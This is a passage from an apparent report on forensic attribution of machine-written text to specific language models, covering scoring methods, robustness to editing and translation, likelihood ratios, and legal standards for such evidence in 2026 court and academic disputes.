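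If the text came from a service with fixed settings, the investigator may be able to estimate them. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) presents algorithms that estimate a service's top_p value, or its top-k value (a limit to the $k$ most probable tokens), from its outputs. They use prompts that have many about equally likely answers. If a service only ever gave 90 of 100 equally likely answers, its top_p value would be about 0.9 or its top-k value 90. A second prompt with 200 equally likely answers would distinguish the two. The estimate describes the service at the time of the queries, and it is of little use if the writer chose the settings.

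### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Suppose the model has already used the first token in the example and the penalty halves that token's weight. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and the expected score rises from 1.03 to 1.14. After a few hundred words, the penalty affects most of the common words and punctuation marks, so even a mild penalty can change the score a lot.

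The one-sided test doesn't help, because the score rises. But the penalty depends only on the earlier tokens, which the investigator can see. With white-box access, the investigator can apply the same penalty while scoring, and can try several values if they don't know the true one.

Classifiers trained on example texts are also sensitive to generation settings. Dubois and colleagues trained one to tell human from machine text. When its machine-written training texts were all generated at temperatures above 1, it was right only 52% of the time on texts generated at temperatures below 1. Training on a mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95% on every setting. Reference texts for attribution should therefore cover the settings the writer might have used.

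### Scoring without the prompt

In the main white-box experiments, Radvand and colleagues gave the evaluator the 30-token prompt before the rest of the text. The error rates therefore apply when the investigator knows exactly what the user typed, which is unusual for a submitted essay.

Without the prompt, the evaluator has to allow for every prompt that might have led to the text. In an idealized case, it gives the true prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(x)$, and the probability of the text is an average over all possible prompts:

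$$p(\text{text})=\sum_{x'}\pi(x')\,p(\text{text}\mid x')\;\ge\;\pi(x)\,p(\text{text}\mid x)$$

Withholding the prompt therefore adds at most $\ln(1/\pi(x))$ nats to the text's total score. For a 20-token request at 3 nats per token, the increase is at most 60 nats, or 0.2 nats per token over a 300-token essay. If the request includes a 700-token article to summarize, the limit is over 2,100 nats, which is too high to be useful. Real chat models fit this idealization only loosely, because developers train them to answer a user and not to write essays without a prompt.

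A missing prompt should affect the candidate comparison less than the one-model test, because it raises every candidate's score, though not equally. Between similar models, the true generator's lead may be only 30 nats over a whole essay, and a difference in how well the models infer the prompt could cancel much of that lead.

Taguchi and colleagues measured how much less accurate detection becomes without the prompt, using summaries by Llama 2 7B Chat and, for most methods, GPT-2 XL as the evaluator. Log-likelihood separated the summaries from human texts with an AUC of 0.998 when the prompt was included, but only 0.474, no better than chance, when it was left out. The AUC for Binoculars, which used two versions of another small model, fell from 0.999 to 0.877.

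The comparison exaggerates the benefit of knowing the prompt. The evaluator scored the machine summaries with the request and source article in its context, but scored the human texts without any prompt. An investigator couldn't do this without already knowing which texts are machine-written. A fairer test would give each human text a matching prompt. The result without prompts doesn't have this flaw and shows that plain log-likelihood can fail completely on an ordinary task.

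A stand-in for the missing prompt can recover some of the loss. *Glimpse* (2024) studied human-versus-machine detection with proprietary models. GPT-4's accuracy as an evaluator ranged from 73% with an empty prompt to 97% with the best of a few handwritten prompts. GPT-3.5 improved from 91% to 96%, and two older base models changed little. This suggests that chat-trained evaluators need a prompt that describes the kind of text being scored.

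For computer code, *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) approximates the missing task description and puts it before the code when scoring. On C++ programs from three models, this method had AUCs of at least 0.91, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for log-likelihood alone. The two methods also use different scores, so the added description may not account for the whole gain.

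Both studies are about human-versus-machine detection. An investigator comparing candidate models should give each one the same stand-in prompt. A prompt inferred from the disputed text makes that text more predictable no matter who wrote it, so the investigator should also infer prompts for the reference texts before setting a threshold.

### Hidden instructions and retrieved documents

The user's request may be only part of the model's input. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. The product may also search the web or a company's files and add the documents it finds to the model's context. An evaluator without this material will assign low probabilities to names, figures and phrases that the generator copied from it.

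A persona in the system prompt may reduce a well-trained method's accuracy only slightly, since ATLAS stayed accurate when Ko and colleagues tested it on new kinds of text generated with a persona. But a persona is a milder change than a product's detailed rules on tone, length and format.

Even if the investigator finds the documents, they cause a second problem by leaving the model fewer choices of its own. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained text classifiers to tell apart eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. On prompts from a new collection, the classifier named the right model for 95% of arguments and advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. It was right for only 36% of rewriting tasks and 39% of texts that combined given sources, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

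These classifiers didn't use next-token probabilities, so a missing prompt couldn't have distorted their scores. The more likely cause is that reworking someone else's text limits how much of the model's own style appears.

If the text came from a known product, the investigator can generate reference texts through that product, which applies the same hidden instructions. If the source documents are available, the investigator should give them to every candidate model during scoring. Copied passages will then contribute almost nothing to the scores, so the investigator should count only the remaining text toward the required length.

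### Updates under the same name

A provider can retrain, compress or reconfigure a model without renaming it. Liu and colleagues list fine-tuning, reduced numerical precision and changes to the prompt or policy among the ordinary changes that an identifying signal must withstand. Scoring a text from the old version with the new one will usually raise the score and can cause a false negative.

The best evidence on updates comes from versions that developers announced. ATLAS was about 15 percentage points less accurate on later versions, even though it only had to name the model family. Naming the version is harder. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

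Modarres and colleagues also changed Llama 3.1 8B gradually by training a small add-on with mathematics problems and increasing the add-on's strength in steps from zero to full. Texts from neighboring steps were nearly indistinguishable, but the texts became easier to tell from the original model's as the strength increased. A provider that made many small updates could therefore leave an investigator's references out of date without any single update being noticeable.

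If a model's weights are downloadable, the investigator can avoid the problem by keeping a copy. For a closed model, the investigator should date every reference text and use those closest in date to the disputed one. Regularly repeating a fixed set of prompts, such as the one-word questions that Bruckner used to check services, could show when a model has changed.

### What editing did to detection on RAID

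RAID, the collection that Radvand and colleagues scored with a small Falcon model, covers 11 models and eight genres, from recipes to research abstracts. It contains about 6 million texts, including the edited copies. The table shows the share of machine texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%. Originality is a commercial detector.

| Version of the text | Log-perplexity minus entropy | Binoculars | Originality |
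|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.5% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Paraphrased | 74.2% | 80.3% | 96.7% |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 48.6% | 43.5% | 96.5% |

Editing replaces some of the model's tokens with tokens from another source. The new tokens tend to be less probable under the evaluator, and they also change the context for everything that follows. The entropy correction accounts for text that is unpredictable throughout, but not for isolated odd words in predictable text. Lighter changes, such as alternative spellings, lower the detection rate by only a few percentage points. Some formatting changes also lower it, but the investigator can reverse them by cleaning the text before scoring.

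Originality detected more of the edited texts than of the unaltered ones, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the edits. Signs of editing may help show that a text isn't ordinary human writing, but they don't reveal which model wrote the first draft.

The 82.5% is an average over very different conditions. The detection rate was 99.4% for open chat models that always chose the most probable token, but 54.0% for sampled text from open models without chat training. Adding a repetition penalty to the second group raised the rate to 73.3%, while Binoculars' rate fell from 72.4% to 0.6%. Radvand and colleagues explain that a penalty can make words more surprising without raising the entropy. Under their one-sided rule, this should make texts harder to detect, so the improvement remains unexplained.

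All the RAID results are for human-versus-machine detection. A text that passes the threshold could come from any of the 11 models, so the 82.5% doesn't measure how often the score could be used to identify the right one.

### Naming the model after editing

There is less evidence on attribution. Shetty and colleagues deliberately excluded attempts to disguise a text from their benchmark of generated books. Guo and colleagues tested rewording and found that it made PROFILER much less accurate.

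Modarres and colleagues provide the most detailed results. A classifier that combined several kinds of features correctly identified which of the same eight models wrote 81% of unaltered texts. Accuracy fell to 78% after another model paraphrased about a third of the sentences, and to 72% after it paraphrased all of them. Removing surface cues such as formatting and punctuation from the fully paraphrased texts lowered accuracy to 56%. With only 50 words of such a text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

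These figures show that some traces survive rewriting, but they come from trained text classifiers and a closed set of dissimilar models, so they don't measure how well next-token probabilities would do. For methods that use those probabilities, a full paraphrase is a new text drawn from the paraphrasing model's distribution. If that model is among the candidates, the comparison might well attribute the text to it, which would correctly identify the model that chose the wording but not the one that wrote the draft.

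Light editing should harm the candidate comparison less than the one-model test, because an unexpected word raises every candidate's score. If a quarter of the words change and the edits favor no candidate, the true generator should keep roughly three quarters of its lead. These predictions are based on how the scores add up and need testing on edited texts by closely related models.

### Translation

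The translator chooses the words of a translated text, so the text's next-token probabilities mostly reflect the translator. The content and structure may still carry traces of the original model. Sun and colleagues reported that the models they tested remained recognizable after another model translated or summarized their answers, but they too used a text classifier.

More studies have tested a related problem, in which models write directly in several languages and a classifier trained on one language is tested on another. After training on English, Modarres and colleagues' combined classifier, without its word-based features, correctly classified 39% of Chinese texts and 35% of Persian texts.

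Greco and colleagues found near-zero scores for TRACE and N-GRAM across languages when the methods could decline to name a model. Without that option, N-GRAM trained on English books scored 0.76 on German, 0.53 on Spanish and 0.14 on Chinese, so the earlier low scores came partly from confidence thresholds that didn't suit the new language. TRACE still did poorly, and no version trained on English scored above 0.44 on any language.

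### Texts with more than one author

Many texts are written partly by people and partly by machines. Radvand and colleagues cite a publisher's finding that 36% of the abstracts in 7,177 submitted manuscripts contained some AI-generated text, while authors disclosed any in only 9% of the papers. The answer to which model wrote such a text may differ from paragraph to paragraph.

An average score doesn't show that a text is part human and part model. Suppose the suspected model wrote half of a text and a person wrote the other half, which scores one nat above the model's benchmark. The average is then 0.5 nats above the benchmark. If the tolerance is also 0.5, chance could put the text on either side of the cutoff.

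Scoring the text in sections can help. With two candidate models, the investigator can plot the running difference between their total scores, which tends to rise where one model wrote and fall where the other did. If the models differ by 0.1 nats per token, the earlier estimate implies that each stretch must be about 110 tokens long to be attributed, so a single inserted sentence would be too short to detect. Testing many sections also produces more false positives. With 20 independent sections and a 1% false positive rate for each, the chance of at least one is 18%.

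Ko and colleagues suggest that future work identify the source of each part of a text with mixed authorship. Like most accuracy figures for attribution, theirs come from texts that a single model wrote in full.

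## Using an attribution as evidence

A court or a university panel has to decide who wrote one particular text. The chance that a test has attributed the text correctly depends on both the test's error rates and how plausible the attribution was before anyone ran the test. If a test wrongly attributes 1% of other sources' texts to a model, an attributed text doesn't necessarily have a 99% chance of being the model's work. Lawyers call the mistake of assuming that it does the prosecutor's fallacy.

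### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists separate the strength of a result from the plausibility of the accusation. They measure the strength with a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{the named model wrote the text})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{a stated alternative wrote it})}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test that the model wrote the text are the prior odds (the odds before the test) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result doesn't help to decide whether the model wrote the text.

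Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, and a banned model wrote 2% of them. The test attributes 96% of the model's texts to it and 1% of other texts, the rates Radvand and colleagues measured for Llama 3 on Wikipedia passages. It picks out 192 of the model's 200 essays and 98 of the other 9,800. The model wrote 66% of these 290 essays. The likelihood ratio is 96% divided by 1%, or 96, and multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 98 by this ratio gives odds of 192 to 98.

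The 1% false positive rate came from an experiment in which every text not written by the model was written by a human. If students who avoid the banned model use its sibling instead, the rate could be much higher. The table uses an assumed rate of 10% for the sibling.

| Source of the other 9,800 essays | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model wrote an attributed essay |
|---|---|---|---|
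| People | 1% | 96 | 66% |
| People (90%) and the sibling model (10%) | 1.9% | 51 | 51% |
| The sibling model | 10% | 9.6 | 16% |

The prior matters just as much. If other evidence shows that a student used one of the two models, and each is equally likely, the same ratio of 9.6 gives a 91% chance that the student used the banned one. An analyst should therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the people who know the rest of the case. Those people should not count the same evidence twice. For example, a lecturer who became suspicious because an essay sounded like ChatGPT may have noticed the same predictable wording that the test measures.

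The alternative hypothesis may also need to specify a particular kind of writer. Radvand and colleagues cite an evaluation in which neural detectors classified as machine-written 48% to 76% of the essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL English exam. If a test had a false positive rate of 48% for such writers and still caught 96% of the model's texts, its likelihood ratio would be 2. A positive result would then raise a prior probability of 2% to only about 4%.

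### Why the verdict is less informative than the score

A text that barely passes a threshold is weaker evidence than one that passes easily. Suppose the gap between log-perplexity and entropy averages 0 nats for the suspected model's own texts and 0.3 nats for a sibling's, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 96% of the model's texts and 11% of the sibling's fall below a one-sided threshold of 0.175, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 9.

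A text with a gap of 0 is 90 times as probable under the suspected model as under the sibling. A text with a gap of 0.17 also passes, but it is nearly twice as probable under the sibling. If the analyst reported only that the second text had passed, a panel would multiply the odds by 9 when it should roughly halve them.

The difference between two candidate models' total log-probabilities for a text is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a lead of 30 nats corresponds to a ratio of about ten trillion if the analyst used the right weights, prompt and settings and nobody edited the text. Because an error in any of these can make the ratio wrong, it is safer to treat the lead as an ordinary score and check how often texts of known source get one as large.

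The number of known texts limits how strong a claim the check can support. A test with no false positives on 50 texts could still have a true false positive rate of 7%. If it catches 96% of the model's texts, it would then support a likelihood ratio of only about 14. With 500 texts, the ratio rises to about 130. Larger ratios require assumptions about how the scores behave beyond the tested range.

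Even these figures assume that the test texts are independent. In a study of AI detectors, the research group Epoch AI used five passages from each of 99 authors, and it cautions that the human passages are therefore not fully independent. If a detector misjudges one passage by an author, it may well misjudge the others. Two detectors that react to similar features of a text may also make the same errors, so an analyst can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios.

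### What a report should disclose

A good report gives another analyst enough detail to repeat the test, and shows the decision-maker which explanations the test left out. It should include:

- the candidate models, with exact versions and dates, and any plausible sources that the analyst didn't test
- the evaluator, and whether the analyst read its exact probabilities, estimated them by sampling or used a surrogate
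- the length of the text in tokens, not counting quotations and boilerplate
- the assumed prompt and generation settings, and how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions
- the texts used to set the threshold and, separately, those used to check it, with their number, genre, language and kind of author
- the error rates for each alternative source, with confidence intervals
- every test that the analyst ran on the disputed text, including any that pointed the other way

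Epoch AI's study includes specific disclosures of this kind. The researchers used only the detector versions available in June 2026 because companies can update their detectors without notice. They state that they tested only one way of evading detection, imitating a writer's style from five sample passages, and didn't test paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

The analyst also needs to be able to call a result inconclusive, under a rule set before seeing the score. The rule might cover any likelihood ratio between 1/10 and 10, or any text below a minimum length. Validation results should show how often this happens and give the false positive rate both with and without the inconclusive texts. Suppose that, out of 100 texts by a sibling model, the analyst wrongly attributes five to the suspected model, correctly rejects 45 and calls 50 inconclusive. The false positive rate is 5% across all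 the texts but 10% among those with a definite answer.

A usable conclusion might be: "This score is about nine times as probable for an essay by the March version of Model A as for one by the April version of Model B. We tested 400 essays of similar length from each. We did not test whether a person or a third model wrote it." A "90% match with Model A" would be much less useful, because the reader couldn't tell what the percentage measured or what Model A was being compared with.

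### Expert evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors that judges consider under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* decisions: whether the technique is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists in the field.

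Attribution based on next-token probabilities can be tested. The error rate is the hardest factor to satisfy, because most published rates come from unedited texts with a known prompt, and the disputed text may differ greatly from those. Mikros argues that the uncertainties of AI-text detection already raise doubts about its admissibility. He also expects forensic linguists to be asked more often which model wrote a text, and cites a classifier that distinguished closely related systems such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy. That classifier was trained on computer programs, so a court would need separate evidence that the method works on essays or letters.

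Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony, including testimony based on AI tools. The side that offers the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. The rule doesn't clearly apply when someone with no expertise runs a program and presents its output.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to move it forward (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain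 how the system produced its output, and it would require reasonable notice to the opposing side. It would need a new round of public comment.

Rule 707 is therefore not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

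The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask: whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opposing side has enough information to challenge it. A certificate that a printout came from a particular program would establish that the printout is authentic, but not that it is reliable.

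A white-box test is easy to reproduce because the other side can download the same weights and repeat the calculation. The provider of a closed model may have retired the relevant version before the case reaches court. A commercial detector may not be open to inspection. Radvand and colleagues report that Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector after noting that the university did not know how the tool worked.

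Radvand and colleagues argue that a disciplinary case needs a transparent method with explicit error guarantees, as well as a low measured false positive rate. The draft note would normally exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that objection. For attribution, good validation is probably more useful than a theorem, because the guarantee for the one-model test depends on a minimum separation from an unknown source, which nobody can check in a real case. Anyone with suitable texts can measure how often the test fails on them. Transparency still matters, because it lets the other side find mistakes.

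Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, suggests closing the gap in the rules differently, by treating AI statements as hearsay (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, but its exceptions would still allow some AI statements. The committee thought the rule unlikely to apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

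Bellin's approach would cover a witness who pasted an essay into a chatbot, asked whether it wrote the text and repeated the answer in court. That answer isn't an attribution test, because a chatbot ordinarily has no record of what it wrote for other users and its reply doesn't give the probabilities of the essay's words.

The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for disputes over fabricated evidence, including text. Someone who claimed that generative AI had fabricated a letter would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and an attribution might help with that. The side relying on the letter would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

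### What the disputes of 2026 teach about proof

Universities and publishers don't have to follow the rules of evidence, but their decisions can still be challenged in court. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled a finding that a first-year student had used AI to write a history essay. The professor had relied on a Turnitin score of 100%. The student denied the accusation and submitted results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which he said put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

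Marber, a judge of New York's trial court, ordered the university to clear the student's record without deciding whether the student had used AI or whether Turnitin was accurate. A court reviewing a private university's discipline considers only whether the decision was arbitrary or broke the university's own rules. Marber found that the professor had undermined the accusation in an email he sent after the university's finding. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and he encouraged the student to contest the result. The university had also ignored the other detectors' results, denied the student an adviser and let the official who issued the finding handle the appeal.

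Adelphi's conduct code required a finding to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, which means more likely than not. In the earlier example, the chance that the model wrote an attributed essay was 66% if the alternative was a human writer, which would meet that standard, but only 16% if the alternative was the sibling model. Even at 66%, a panel that acted on the test alone would be wrong in about one case in three.

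Even three detector scores don't settle such a case unless the panel knows how each detector performs on both human-written and AI-written text. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five detectors on ten articles that the guild had published by 2022. Pangram scored all ten as 0% AI-written, and Originality.ai scored none above 1%. ZeroGPT, one of the detectors in the Adelphi case, scored four of the ten above 50%. Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71% or higher.

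These results are enough to reject Sidekicker.ai as evidence, but they can't show that Pangram is reliable. All ten texts were by people, so a program that labelled every text human would have had a perfect score. A likelihood ratio also requires the detection rate on machine-written texts. Ten correct results out of ten are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 31%. The guild also notes that it is unclear what the detectors' percentages measure. A score of 100% might mean that the program classed every sentence as machine-written, not that its confidence was 100%.

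The guild, which represents authors, says publishers should never rely on detectors alone. It asks publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a full opportunity to respond. It also argues that cancelling a contract solely because of a detector result would be a breach.

An inquiry can instead examine how a text was written, as one into the Commonwealth Short Story Prize did. In May 2026, readers pointed out that Pangram had scored one of the winning stories as 100% AI-generated. According to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026), the Commonwealth Foundation questioned the winners about how they wrote their stories, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. It cleared all the regional winners. The foundation used no AI tools in the review because of concerns about artistic ownership and consent,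 according to a statement quoted by Scroll.in. The Caine Prize for African Writing also confirmed its 2026 winner in November, after a month-long internal review of suspected AI use.

Screening every entry to such a competition would run into the base-rate problem. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 writers entered. If nearly all of them wrote their own stories, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag almost 80 honest writers.

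The Adelphi and Commonwealth disputes were about whether the writers had used AI, not which model they had used. The Adelphi complaint named Grammarly, but Turnitin's score didn't identify it. The professor had asked the student about Grammarly, and reported that the student said he had used it but had not had AI write the essay. The US government's accusations of distillation name specific models, but they aren't based on published text statistics either. So none of these cases is a precedent for holding someone responsible because of a statistical attribution to a named model. Companies may run such tests internally without publishing the results.

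### From the model to a person or a developer

A strong attribution supports only the claim that a model produced the words. It does not establish that a particular person used the model or that its developer is responsible for the result.

The person who submits a text may have received it from someone else. The student at Adelphi had help with his essay from a tutor in a university support program, and a book may pass through a ghostwriter and several editors. The text alone also doesn't show whether the person asked the model to write an essay from nothing or gave it a complete draft to translate or polish.

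The provider's logs can be much stronger evidence than any score. If a model's text averages 2.2 nats per token, the probability that it generates one particular 300-token essay is about $e^{-660}$, or 1 in $10^{287}$, so a verbatim match in the logs is not a coincidence. But the investigator has to check that the words first appeared in the model's reply. If a student pasted in a finished essay and asked the model to correct the spelling, the logged reply would be almost identical to the student's own essay. The investigator also has to check the date, because someone could create a match later by asking the model to repeat the essay.

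A log identifies an account, but linking the account to a person may require payment, device or sign-in records. The lack of a match doesn't rule anyone out, because the provider may have deleted the record, or the person may have used another service or run a downloaded model.

Drafts can help an accused writer as well as an investigator. A version history in which arguments change and sentences move over several days is much more probable if the person wrote the text than if they copied it from a model. A single clean draft is weaker evidence either way, since some people write offline or don't keep drafts. A decision-maker can weigh drafts with the same ratio, by comparing how probable they are under each explanation and considering how easily someone could have produced them afterward.

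The developer's responsibility also depends on law and on facts outside the text, which even a likelihood ratio of a million in favor of a model would not establish. The investigator needs to know whether the developer's own service produced the output or whether someone else ran a downloaded copy, possibly a modified one. The user's prompt matters, as do the instructions added by any company that built a product on the model. Records of safety tests and earlier incidents may show what the developer knew and which safeguards it had in place.

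### Where attribution is most useful

Attribution is easiest to justify inside an organization that has approved some models and banned others. The organization may have complete logs for its approved models, so it can search them before running any statistical test. If the logs don't contain the text, a comparison with the banned models becomes more useful. But if the approved assistant and a banned product run the same underlying model, only records can distinguish them. A weak attribution may be enough reason to ask an employee which tool they used, but not to fire them.

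A book provides plenty of text to test, and an analyst can examine each chapter separately. But the publisher usually cares more about whether the author broke the contract than about which model they used. The model matters mainly if the contract allows one tool and not another, or if the author says they used a model that fits the text badly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a study in which researchers used Pangram to estimate the amount of AI text in 14,419 self-published books. Researchers can accept some errors about individual books in a survey like this if they know the error rates and correct the totals, but that correction doesn't help a publisher decide whether to cancel one book.

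Influence operations often produce many short posts, which an investigator can pool if other evidence suggests that they share a source. If two accounts use the same model, that is only weak evidence that one operator runs both. If a third of unrelated machine-written accounts use that model, and an operator always uses the same model, the match has a likelihood ratio of 3. A model's country of origin does not identify the operator's country, because anyone can run a downloadable model, and an operator might choose one to cast suspicion on someone else. Shared payment details, sign-in addresses or provider logs would be better evidence of who was responsible.

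The conflict of interest is greatest when harmful output is being traced to a provider. The provider can run a far better test than an outsider because it has the exact weights, the old versions and the logs, but it may also have the most to lose from the result. Courts or regulators could give an independent analyst access to the relevant model version under confidentiality rules. The analyst would need to consider modified copies of the model and any models trained on the provider's outputs as alternative sources.
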